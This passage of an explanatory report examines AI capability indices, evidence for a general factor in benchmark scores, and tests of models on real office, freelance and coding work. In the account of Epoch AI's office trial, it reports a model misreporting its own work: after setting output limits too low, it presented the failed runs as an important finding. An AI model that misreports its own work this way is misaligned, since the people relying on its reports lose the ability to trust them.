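Gemini's interval overlaps those of o1 and o3, so its place between them is uncertain. The intervals for o1 and o3 don't overlap, so o3's lead over o1 is fairly secure. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no interval.

The intervals allow for noise in the scores and gaps in the table, but not for a poor selection of tests. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They add that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, as it did for the law test. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, which they call a simplification. A principal components analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension.

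Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But this depends on the curve in the formula, which Ho and colleagues chose because it was simple and scores tend to roughly follow it. Another curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The index's units are still better than raw percentages because they account for each test's difficulty and slope.

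Google DeepMind paid for the original study, and two of its employees helped write it. Epoch AI says the index is an independent product to which it holds full rights. Since the code is public, a rival that distrusts the index can recalculate it with different tests.

### The case for one number

Index makers' main defence is that users want one number. Artificial Analysis accepts that its index has limits and may not suit every use, but considers it "a more useful synthesis" than any other way of comparing models. A developer choosing among dozens of models won't study nine tests for each. Without an index, many would probably rely on one famous benchmark or on the table in a launch announcement, both of which a company can influence more easily than an index.

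Ho and colleagues have some evidence that a combined score is more informative than a typical single test. They compared their estimates with "time horizons" measured by METR, a research group. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, beyond which its success rate drops below a set level. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each of those comparisons used at most 13 models. The time horizon is itself a test result, so this is evidence that the index predicts other tests, and weaker evidence that it predicts performance in real jobs.

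If the component scores are available, as Artificial Analysis's are, readers can also make a ranking that suits their work better than the published one. A model that wins every test comes first under any weights. If different models win different tests, readers can choose weights that match their work. In the example of A and B, A has the higher weighted average only if coding makes up more than about 47% of the reader's work.

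## Testing whether general capability is one dimension

The weights that a combined score gives to different subjects matter to a reader choosing between a model that is good at coding and one that is good at law. They would hardly matter if models good at one were nearly always good at the other. The best argument for a single score is that this is mostly true.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports positive correlations, averaging 0.82, in all 28 pairs of eight older benchmarks that range from common sense to programming. Anyone who knows how a model did on several of these eight can make a decent guess about the rest.

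Human test scores show this pattern too. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer notes that the largest dimension in human test scores usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Different collections of tests give almost the same g, and g predicts performance at work. If AI models have a similar dimension, an index that captures it could be useful well beyond the tests it includes.

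### How to tell whether one number is enough

The usual method is principal component analysis. Suppose a tester gives many models three tests, in coding, law and mathematics, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.8. The tester rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The tester then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the tester could increase the variance just by using bigger weights.

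The three tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is

(1/3) × (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) = 2.6

The 3 × 1 comes from the tests' variances and the 6 × 0.8 from the three correlations, each of which counts twice. The sum of the three test scores is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or 87%. Two smaller components account for the other 0.4. They describe how a model departs from its overall level, such as by doing better at law than its coding score would suggest.

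With k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The share of variance explained by the first principal component can't fall below 1/k, where k is the number of tests, so three completely unrelated tests would still give 33%. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 67% with three tests and 54% with twelve. A high percentage from a few tests is therefore weaker evidence of a single dimension than it looks.

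Chance can also produce a large component when there are few models. In a check called parallel analysis, researchers shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, and keep only the components larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled scores. Some researchers use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. It sets aside the variation peculiar to each test and divides up only the shared part, so a factor with 72% of the shared variance has less than 72% of the total.

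### What the studies found

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the group's index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar. The exact share is uncertain because many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models.

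*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a stronger general factor in scores from Artificial Analysis's website. Kearns and Zhu, cited earlier on validity, also found one large factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
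| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of shared variance |

These studies are less independent than they look. Zhu also took his scores from Artificial Analysis, and he counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five tests, on models ranging from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the much stronger reasoning models of late 2024 and after. Kearns used a single, entirely multiple-choice benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Still, every study found one dimension much larger than the rest, so there is no serious doubt that a general factor exists.

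The number of smaller dimensions is much less settled. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising long documents and making ethical judgments. They added factors until they had explained 85% of the variance, a looser rule than parallel analysis. Kearns settled on five factors. Zhu found support for only one, as did Haznitrama and colleagues. The count therefore depends on the models, the tests and the rule for when to stop adding factors.

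Epoch AI also found a second component, although it only just passed the comparison with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is where the name "Claudiness" comes from. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, so the component could just as well describe what OpenAI's models had in common.

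### One large factor and several small ones

The most detailed test of the structure comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They took more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. They preferred one in which

chance of a right answer = σ(a × g + b × s − d)

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its additional ability on that benchmark, and d is the question's difficulty. The numbers a and b set how much the question depends on each ability, and σ converts the result into a probability.

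Hardy and colleagues compared the structures by having each one predict answers it had not been fitted to. Given one right and one wrong answer, a structure with only g assigned the right one a higher probability about 90% of the time. Adding the benchmark-specific abilities raised this to 95%. A structure with six separate abilities and no general one also reached 95%, but could not account for the correlations between benchmarks. A more complicated version fitted those correlations slightly better but predicted new answers much worse, at 77%, a sign that it had fitted noise.

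Larger models had more general ability, and this relationship was very stable. But the part of the score specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, depended on how developers had tuned the model after its initial training and hardly at all on size. A small company can therefore raise its IFEval score a lot without making its model more capable overall.

Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by g alone. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard ranking, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A model can get into that group through tuning that helps on one or two benchmarks, so the leaderboard was a very poor guide to which of the strong models was strongest. These were open models, many of them variations on the same few originals. The top ranks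 may change less under the same test among independently developed commercial models.

Grouping questions by benchmark explained only part of the pattern that g left unexplained. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. Questions from different benchmarks evidently share features that neither g nor the grouping by benchmark captures.

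### Several causes can produce the same correlation

A general factor is a pattern in a table of scores. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether Spearman's g corresponds to anything in the brain. The same question applies to AI models, because different causes would produce the same pattern.

The simplest explanation is that one underlying ability helps with every test. Another is that the tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed for people in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 800 of them. Two tests will share about 640 skills, so their correlation will be about 640/800, or 0.8. Three such tests give a first component of 87%, as in the earlier example, even though they have no single ability in common. Language models learn from much of the same web text,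 which could supply many small skills that are useful on many tests.

Time can have the same effect. Suppose coding and law are completely unrelated skills, but companies improve both by 20 points a year. Models come out at an even rate over three years, and each score also deviates from the trend by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. Differences in release date add a variance of 20² × 3²/12 = 300 to each score, and the random deviations add 75. Only the part due to the date is common to both tests, so

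correlation = 300/(300 + 75) = 0.8

Anyone who simulates a thousand such models will get a figure close to this. Parallel analysis won't catch the problem, because the correlation is real and not a matter of chance. The correlation shrinks if the tester compares only models released close together:

| Period over which the models came out | Correlation between the two unrelated skills |
|---|---|
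| Three years | 0.80 |
| One year | 0.31 |
| Six months | 0.10 |
| Same day | 0 |

Epoch AI warns of this effect in its comparison of benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, METR's time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

### How much of the general factor is release date

A researcher can remove the effect of time by fitting a trend line to each test and analysing only how far each model is above or below it. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After he removed the trend, the first component's share of the variation across his five tests fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation was still 0.71, whereas in the invented example it would have dropped to zero.

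Zhu did the same with newer models. Release date accounted for about half the variation in his general factor. Removing its effect cut the factor's share of the shared variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. He had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reported that the prediction failed. Release date therefore explains a good part of the general factor but not most of it.

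These adjusted figures may be too low. If newer models really do have more of a single general ability, subtracting the trend removes some of that ability's effect on the scores, along with any coincidence. Zhu acknowledges this and describes his adjustment as a way to see what the benchmarks measure beyond what can be predicted from a model's release date.

Kearns makes a similar argument about size. His dominant factor was closely related to the number of parameters in a model, and he concludes that it is an illusory stand-in for size. But cars with larger engines tend to be faster, and that doesn't make speed an illusion. His results also contain some evidence against his explanation. When he included size in his analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. When he rescaled the scores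 without including size, the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so it seems to have come mostly from the rescaling.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer found that the first component's share on four older tests fell over time. It was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. He links the fall to specialisation, especially to models that reason at length before answering.

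The last figure comes from four models, which is far too few. When Krakauer shuffled the data for seven models so that their scores were unrelated, the first component's share was still 64% or more about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. The fall from 92% to 77% on five tests is better evidence, but it also rests on only seven models in each period. The later period was half as long as the earlier one, and a narrower range of release dates lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are related in the same way as before. In the latest period, the best models were also close to full marks on some of the four tests, where the remaining differences are mostly noise. When Krakauer pooled models from all the periods, the first component's share on the four tests never dropped below 90%. He calls the results provisional, and he did not statistically confirm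 a second factor in any of the paper's analyses.

He also argues that models gain some skills at the expense of others. After he removed the general factor from the five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation is an arithmetic effect of removing the general factor. Subtracting a model's overall level leaves scores that add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For k tests, this produces an average correlation of −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five. The two clearly positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), are more informative.

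### The choice of tests and models

A post on the *ADELE technical blog* criticises Epoch AI's analysis for relying mostly on reasoning and mathematics tests. It argues that a researcher who analyses ten reasoning tests will find a strong reasoning factor and may call it general. The post recommends defining a set of basic abilities in advance instead of extracting them from whatever scores exist.

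The post also sees a contradiction between the idea that models have only one to three underlying abilities and the common description of them as "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. These two ideas are easier to reconcile than that. If the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance on a test, the typical error in predicting a model's score from it is

√(1 − 0.75) = 0.5

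or half of the standard deviation of all the models' scores. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the prediction will typically be off by 10 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between leading models. A strong general factor therefore leaves plenty of room for jaggedness. Maimon and colleagues give an example of two models with nearly equal Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, that had clearly different strengths.

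The number of dimensions also depends on who takes the tests. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which places groups of human experts on Epoch AI's scale, acknowledges that a single axis works "only approximately" for models and less well once people are included. Haznitrama and colleagues found a clear case of this with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern. People average about 81% on the version with pictures, according to an earlier study, but the nine people who tried a version written in symbols got only about 43%. The AI models did better with the symbols than with the pictures, so a scale that rates one format as harder than the other can't be right for both groups.

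### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI considers two extreme explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so companies work on all of them.

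The benchmark data would look much the same in either world, but the difference matters a lot for predicting what a model can do. In the deep world, a high index score is evidence that a model will do well even on tasks no company has thought of. In the contingent world, where, as Epoch AI puts it, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for," the score is evidence only about tasks that companies have trained for.

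Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models of 2024 and 2025 did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, because they would have less reason to buy it if general training were enough. But a company might also buy such material because training on one industry's tasks helps with all the others.

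Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence than correlations. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, described earlier, a model became much worse at tests that need little reasoning when it learned mathematics by imitation, but better at them when it learned mathematics through rewards. The first result should be impossible if one ability governs everything, and the second should not happen if each ability has to be trained separately. How much a gain in one skill carries over to others seems to depend on the training method.

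Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, which is to write a benchmark for an unusual skill, make sure that no model has trained on it, and see whether the scores correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would support the deep explanation. Using models released at about the same time would help prevent release dates from creating the correlation.

Finding a skill that is unusual for a model is hard because outsiders can't tell which skills it was trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, a sample of famous unusual tests would be biased against the deep explanation.

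Haznitrama and colleagues made a reasonable first attempt by adapting three tests from neuropsychology, which cover pattern puzzles, spatial working memory and noticing that a rule has changed. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict, but the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09. Because the study included just ten models, the true correlation for the picture version could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is very weak evidence. The models may also have had trouble seeing the pictures, in which case their scores would reveal little about their reasoning.

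Another candidate is EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle to learn from experience. Low scores alone can't separate the two explanations, so a researcher would have to check whether the models with the highest general capability also learn the game fastest.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. Such an average doesn't require an underlying "intelligence", just as a decathlete's total doesn't require a single athletic ability, so some people would say there is no need to test whether general capability is one dimension. This is a good argument for using an index to summarise the tests in it, but not for using it to predict performance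 on other tasks. Somebody also has to decide which tasks count and how often they come up. The paper adds that the average alone is not enough, because one model may fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails on easy ones.

### Predicting tests that a model has not taken

A buyer can also ignore the causes and check how accurately known scores predict unknown ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two dimensions captured the main variation. Its method, BenchPress, uses these dimensions to estimate missing scores. It can't reliably predict scores for a model whose strengths are unlike those of any other model in the data. It also predicts scores on a badly made benchmark as readily as on a good one, so successful prediction does not show that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

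Predicting a newly added model's scores is harder. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) hid all the scores of some models in the BenchPress data, then revealed up to 15 scores for each and tried to predict the others. A standard statistical method did little better than guessing each benchmark's average. A new method, MatrixFormer, cut the typical error by 23%, from 1.179 to 0.907. This improvement is useful, but it isn't enough to justify a buyer skipping a test.

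Unlike these studies, Zhu compared one general number with a fuller profile. He hid one of his twelve benchmarks at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. With the methods that predicted best, three factors gave smaller errors than the general factor alone, both for the four economic benchmarks (those that imitate paid work or test the use of tools) and for the other eight. The gain on the economic benchmarks was small, at about 4% of the variance in the scores. With two other methods, based on decision trees, the general factor alone did better. When Zhu hid an economic benchmark, three similar ones remained to predict it from. On this evidence, using only one number loses some accuracy, but not much on average.

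Kearns tested which way of estimating abilities best predicts an unseen test. For each of his 19 tasks, he estimated five abilities from the other 18, learned from the weaker 80% of models how those abilities related to the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20% on that task. This is close to what people want from an index, which is usually a forecast for a model better than the ones they know.

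| What he used to predict the hidden task | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters only | 3.56 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Five factors, allowing for size and for errors specific to each test | 1.16 |

Scores on other tasks were clearly more useful than a model's size for predicting results on a new test. Kearns presents his own method, in the last row, as an advance on principal components, but it did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in three. He also found no significant difference in his own statistical test (p = 0.637). About 70% of the average advantage came from a single task, which involves working out when someone could have been at a certain place. His results support using other scores to predict a new test, but they don't show which model of ability is right.

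All these predictions are least reliable for models with unusual strengths, which are often the ones buyers most need help with. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its field. A law firm that used the index to shortlist models could exclude one built for contracts without trying it.

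## Comparing scores with real work and choosing what to report

The law firm could find out by giving several models some of its old contracts and seeing which results its lawyers would accept. Researchers use much the same method, with more models and stricter rules, to test whether a score agrees with an outcome outside the test.

### How to test a score against work

The researchers first choose the work, ideally by picking at random from jobs that people in an organisation did recently. They should choose before they see any results, or they may pick jobs that suit the answer they expect. They also write down what a manager or client would accept. Each model then gets the same materials and the same amount of time. The graders shouldn't know which model produced each piece, or whether a person did, because a famous name can affect a grade. Finally, the researchers compare the graders'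 ranking of the models with the benchmark's ranking.

The last step needs more models than most studies have. Six models make 15 pairs. If the benchmark and the graders rank 12 of the pairs the same way, Kendall's tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Even a random order would score at least that high about 7% of the time, because 49 of the 720 possible orders of six models match the benchmark's order on at least 12 pairs.

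Poor agreement can be misleading too, because grades for real work are noisy. If a share R₁ of the variation in benchmark scores is real and a share R₂ of the variation in work grades is real, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

If R₁ is 0.9 and R₂ is 0.5, a benchmark that tracked the quality of work perfectly would have a measured correlation of only 0.67 with it.

### Which work counts

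Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes testing AI on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, and repeating the tests to track progress. The choice of tasks greatly affects the result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three benchmarks that imitate paid work.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Projects that freelancers had completed for clients | Experts in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and lawyers |
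| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare the result with the freelancer's | People compare the result with a professional's | An AI model checks it against a list of facts |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both count how often people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's, yet their best scores were 70 percentage points apart. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a judge can assess by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation, product design and video editing. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. A company could truthfully report that its model matches professionals three quarters of the time or almost never, depending on which professionals it compares the model with.

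The harness matters here as well. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour for projects that took people several days, and the test computers lacked much of the relevant software and could not run Photoshop. The organisers later installed more programs and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the early restrictions don't explain most of the failures.

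The tasks in all three benchmarks are more neatly defined than real work. The model gets one set of instructions, can't ask the client to clarify them, and submits one result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant ones, but its makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on these tests, mainly for isolated tasks that a person delegates and then checks, which is sensible, though their review doesn't test it.

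### Epoch AI's office as a test

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own work, where it knows what it would accept from an employee. In February 2026, one of its researchers tested models on tasks from his job, and the models failed every task. Epoch AI reports that in October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

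In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models' work by the share of Epoch AI's requirements it met. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, at about 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

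In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An employee who did that would have met many of the requirements, such as running the experiment and writing up the results, but the report would still have been wrong. In another example, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

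In November, Hong published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI again graded the work by hand. No model met its standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they may be unreliable at checking their own output.

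GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points higher. The two models were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a buyer who relied on the index would have expected almost no difference. The result is more believable because Epoch AI makes the index and had no obvious reason to want it to fail to show a gap this large.

How secure the gap is depends on the number of tasks and on how much the models' results varied from one task to the next. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the difference between the two models typically strayed from its average by 20 points. The standard error of the gap would be

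20/√11 = 6.0 points

and a gap of 17 points would be hard to put down to luck. If the difference typically strayed by 30 points, the standard error would be 9.0 points and the evidence would be borderline. Even a secure gap would apply only to work like Epoch AI's. A small research group that cares about original ideas and clean charts may rank models differently from an insurer with ten thousand claims to process.

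The finding that every model failed every task also needs careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult, but the results then understate how much of the office's work AI can take over.

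### When the scores pointed the right way

In the October round, the index matched performance on real work more closely. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 points and Fable 5.1 scored 166, among the highest scores of any model at the time, and these two also did best at the work. Models with openly available weights, which Epoch AI puts six to seven months behind the leaders on cybersecurity benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding. The index was therefore a fair guide to which models were worth trying, although a month later it did poorly at showing which of two leading models was better.

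Freelance work shows a similar pattern. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the standard of the paid freelancer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three newer models all did better than any model tested before.

| Model | Share of projects completed to a professional standard | Approximate number out of 240 |
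|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

Someone who looked only at ordinary benchmarks would have correctly expected the newer models to beat the older ones, and Fable 5 to beat Opus 4.8. This is among the better evidence that benchmark scores are related to performance on useful work, because people judged these projects against work that clients had paid for. The evidence is still indirect, because the newer models also had better tools, which probably account for part of the rise, and nobody set out to measure how well earlier scores predicted these results.

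The benchmarks were much worse at predicting the size of the differences. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by less than a point, but Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, so there is little reason to expect it to predict which model will make a good product animation. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on the freelance work was about five projects and could easily be luck.

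### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Programming has clearer outcomes than most office work, since a project's maintainer either accepts a change or doesn't. The coding company Cognition designed its FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark to grade changes by whether a maintainer would accept them.

Cognition contrasts it with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model must build a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list which features to leave out, describe the hidden tests and require a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. A programmer's colleagues rarely write requests this detailed. They report a bug and assume the fix will follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and include tests that would catch the bug if it returned.

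FrontierCode 2.0 therefore includes what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which cover things the request leaves out but a competent programmer would infer. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria than the old one and draws on 55% more projects. It also separates the models better, with Grok 4.7 trailing Claude Opus 5.5 by 17 points, compared with 7 on version 1.1.

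Cognition's benchmark is closer to real work than a test that checks only whether the code runs, but a high score is still a prediction about what maintainers would accept. Maintainers wrote the criteria in advance, and a language model helps apply them. To check the prediction, Cognition could show maintainers a random set of solutions, mixed with changes written by people, and ask which ones they would accept. It could also grade the changes that the projects originally accepted. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the original change, often because its review found subtle faults in the original. If many of the original changes failed, the benchmark would be stricter than maintainers are in practice, which might make it a good standard for code but not a measure of whether code gets accepted.

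Cognition sells Devin, a coding assistant, and opens its announcement by saying that, in its experience with Devin, automated software engineering is "far from solved". The company benefits from a benchmark that makes coding look hard and suggests that Cognition understands it deeply. The results don't look rigged so far, since Cognition's own model did badly on the new version. Outside maintainers wrote the criteria, but Cognition designed the benchmark, audited the tasks and published the results, so a buyer comparing Devin with a rival should want someone else's figures as well.

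### Profiles of ability

If one score doesn't show the differences that matter to a buyer, a tester can publish several. Category scores are the simplest kind, but they depend on how someone sorted the tests into categories. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which describes each question by what it requires and each model in the same terms.

They began with 18 scales of difficulty. Some cover mental operations, such as logical reasoning, keeping track of relevant details and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Others cover subject knowledge, and a few cover features of the task itself, such as how unusual it is. Each scale has a written guide with examples, and its levels run from 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, to 5 and above.

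A language model then used these guides to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A question about a chemical reaction might get 4 for scientific knowledge, 2 for reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's thoughts. The ratings describe the question, so they stay the same whichever model takes the test.

Next, the researchers compared each model's answers with the ratings. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions that need level 2 reasoning, 70% at level 3 and 40% at level 4. Its success rate falls to 50% about two thirds of the way from level 3 to level 4, so its reasoning ability is about 3.7. Repeating this for every scale gives the model an ability profile. A buyer can use the profile to see how difficult a task can get on each scale before the model fails half the time.

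The last step is to predict results on new questions. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on each question's 18 ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. The program can then use a new question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, these predictions were right about 88% of the time.

That figure should be compared with a simple baseline. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. Raising that to 88% would cut wrong predictions by 40%, which is useful but less impressive than 88% sounds. Stronger evidence for the method is that it beat more opaque prediction methods by a wider margin on types of task it had not been trained on, since most buyers need predictions for such tasks.

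ADeLe also has an advantage over factor analysis because its scales have meanings fixed in advance. A buyer can act on "this model struggles when it has to keep track of many details" more easily than on "this model is low on the third factor". But somebody had to choose the 18 scales, and a language model's ratings can be wrong. The original study used mostly short questions and models that are now old. A week of office work depends on planning, noticing mistakes and asking for help at the right moment, and a profile based on single questions may miss how errors build up. A company could also advertise only the flattering parts of a profile, as easily as it picks flattering benchmarks.

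### Audit trails and private tests

All these alternatives depend on sound test items. Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for leaderboards that would let readers check the items, because publishers would have to disclose any that are faulty or leaked and give a second score without them.

The second score can change how a result looks. For example, two models might both score 60% on a test of 100 items, 20 of which are faulty.

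| | Faulty items (20) | Sound items (80) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 62.5% | 60% |
| Model B | 20% | 70% | 60% |

B scores 7.5 points higher on the items with working tests. A may have made up the difference by guessing what the faulty tests required or by remembering the original solutions. A leaderboard with only the last column would show a tie, and repeated testing would not correct it.

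Epoch AI already audits other people's benchmarks. In the batch it announced in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on four. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the older version of Cognition's test "Not enough info". Buyers are therefore relying largely on Cognition's own account of the test's quality, though the label is not evidence that the test is bad.

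Benchmarks are hard to audit mainly because their makers want to keep the items secret, so that they stay out of training data. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) describes an extended benchmark whose makers keep all 400 cases private, with 100 each for investment banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine. Outsiders therefore can't check the cases for mistakes.

The three benchmarks of paid work show how much harder it is to check a benchmark when few of its tasks are public. OpenAI has published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, so Brand and Burnham could test the web links in them and read the instructions. They found two tasks that relied on pages no longer available. About 5% were set in a period that has since passed, including one that requires a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can search the web might look up what happened. For the Remote Labor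 Index, they could examine only 10 of the 240 projects. If 10% of the 240 had a serious fault, a random sample of 10 would include none of the faulty projects about a third of the time.

A private set also makes it harder to repeat a result. AutomationBench, the test of business tasks on which Meta and OpenAI reported such different scores for the same model, has 600 public tasks. EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, the manual for a program that runs the test, explains that the software company Zapier uses a separate private set for the official leaderboard, so scores on the public tasks are only "directional". If one company used the public tasks and the other used the private ones, that could explain part of the difference between their scores.

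Benchmark makers can keep some of the benefits of both secret and public items. They can publish a random sample large enough to audit, let an independent reviewer see the rest, and release old items when they replace them. They can also publish most of Ganhotra's audit trail, including the number of faulty items and the score without them, while keeping the items secret. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but that is easier than trusting a company that sells one of the models.

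### A buyer with two tied models

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks these scores down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so a software company would have had reason to start with Fable despite its slightly lower overall score. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the same weakness in software engineering in tests by Kan and colleagues.

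An invented example shows how a buyer might go further. An insurance firm is choosing between models X and Y, which both score 60 on an index that weights three kinds of work equally. Most of the firm's work involves documents.

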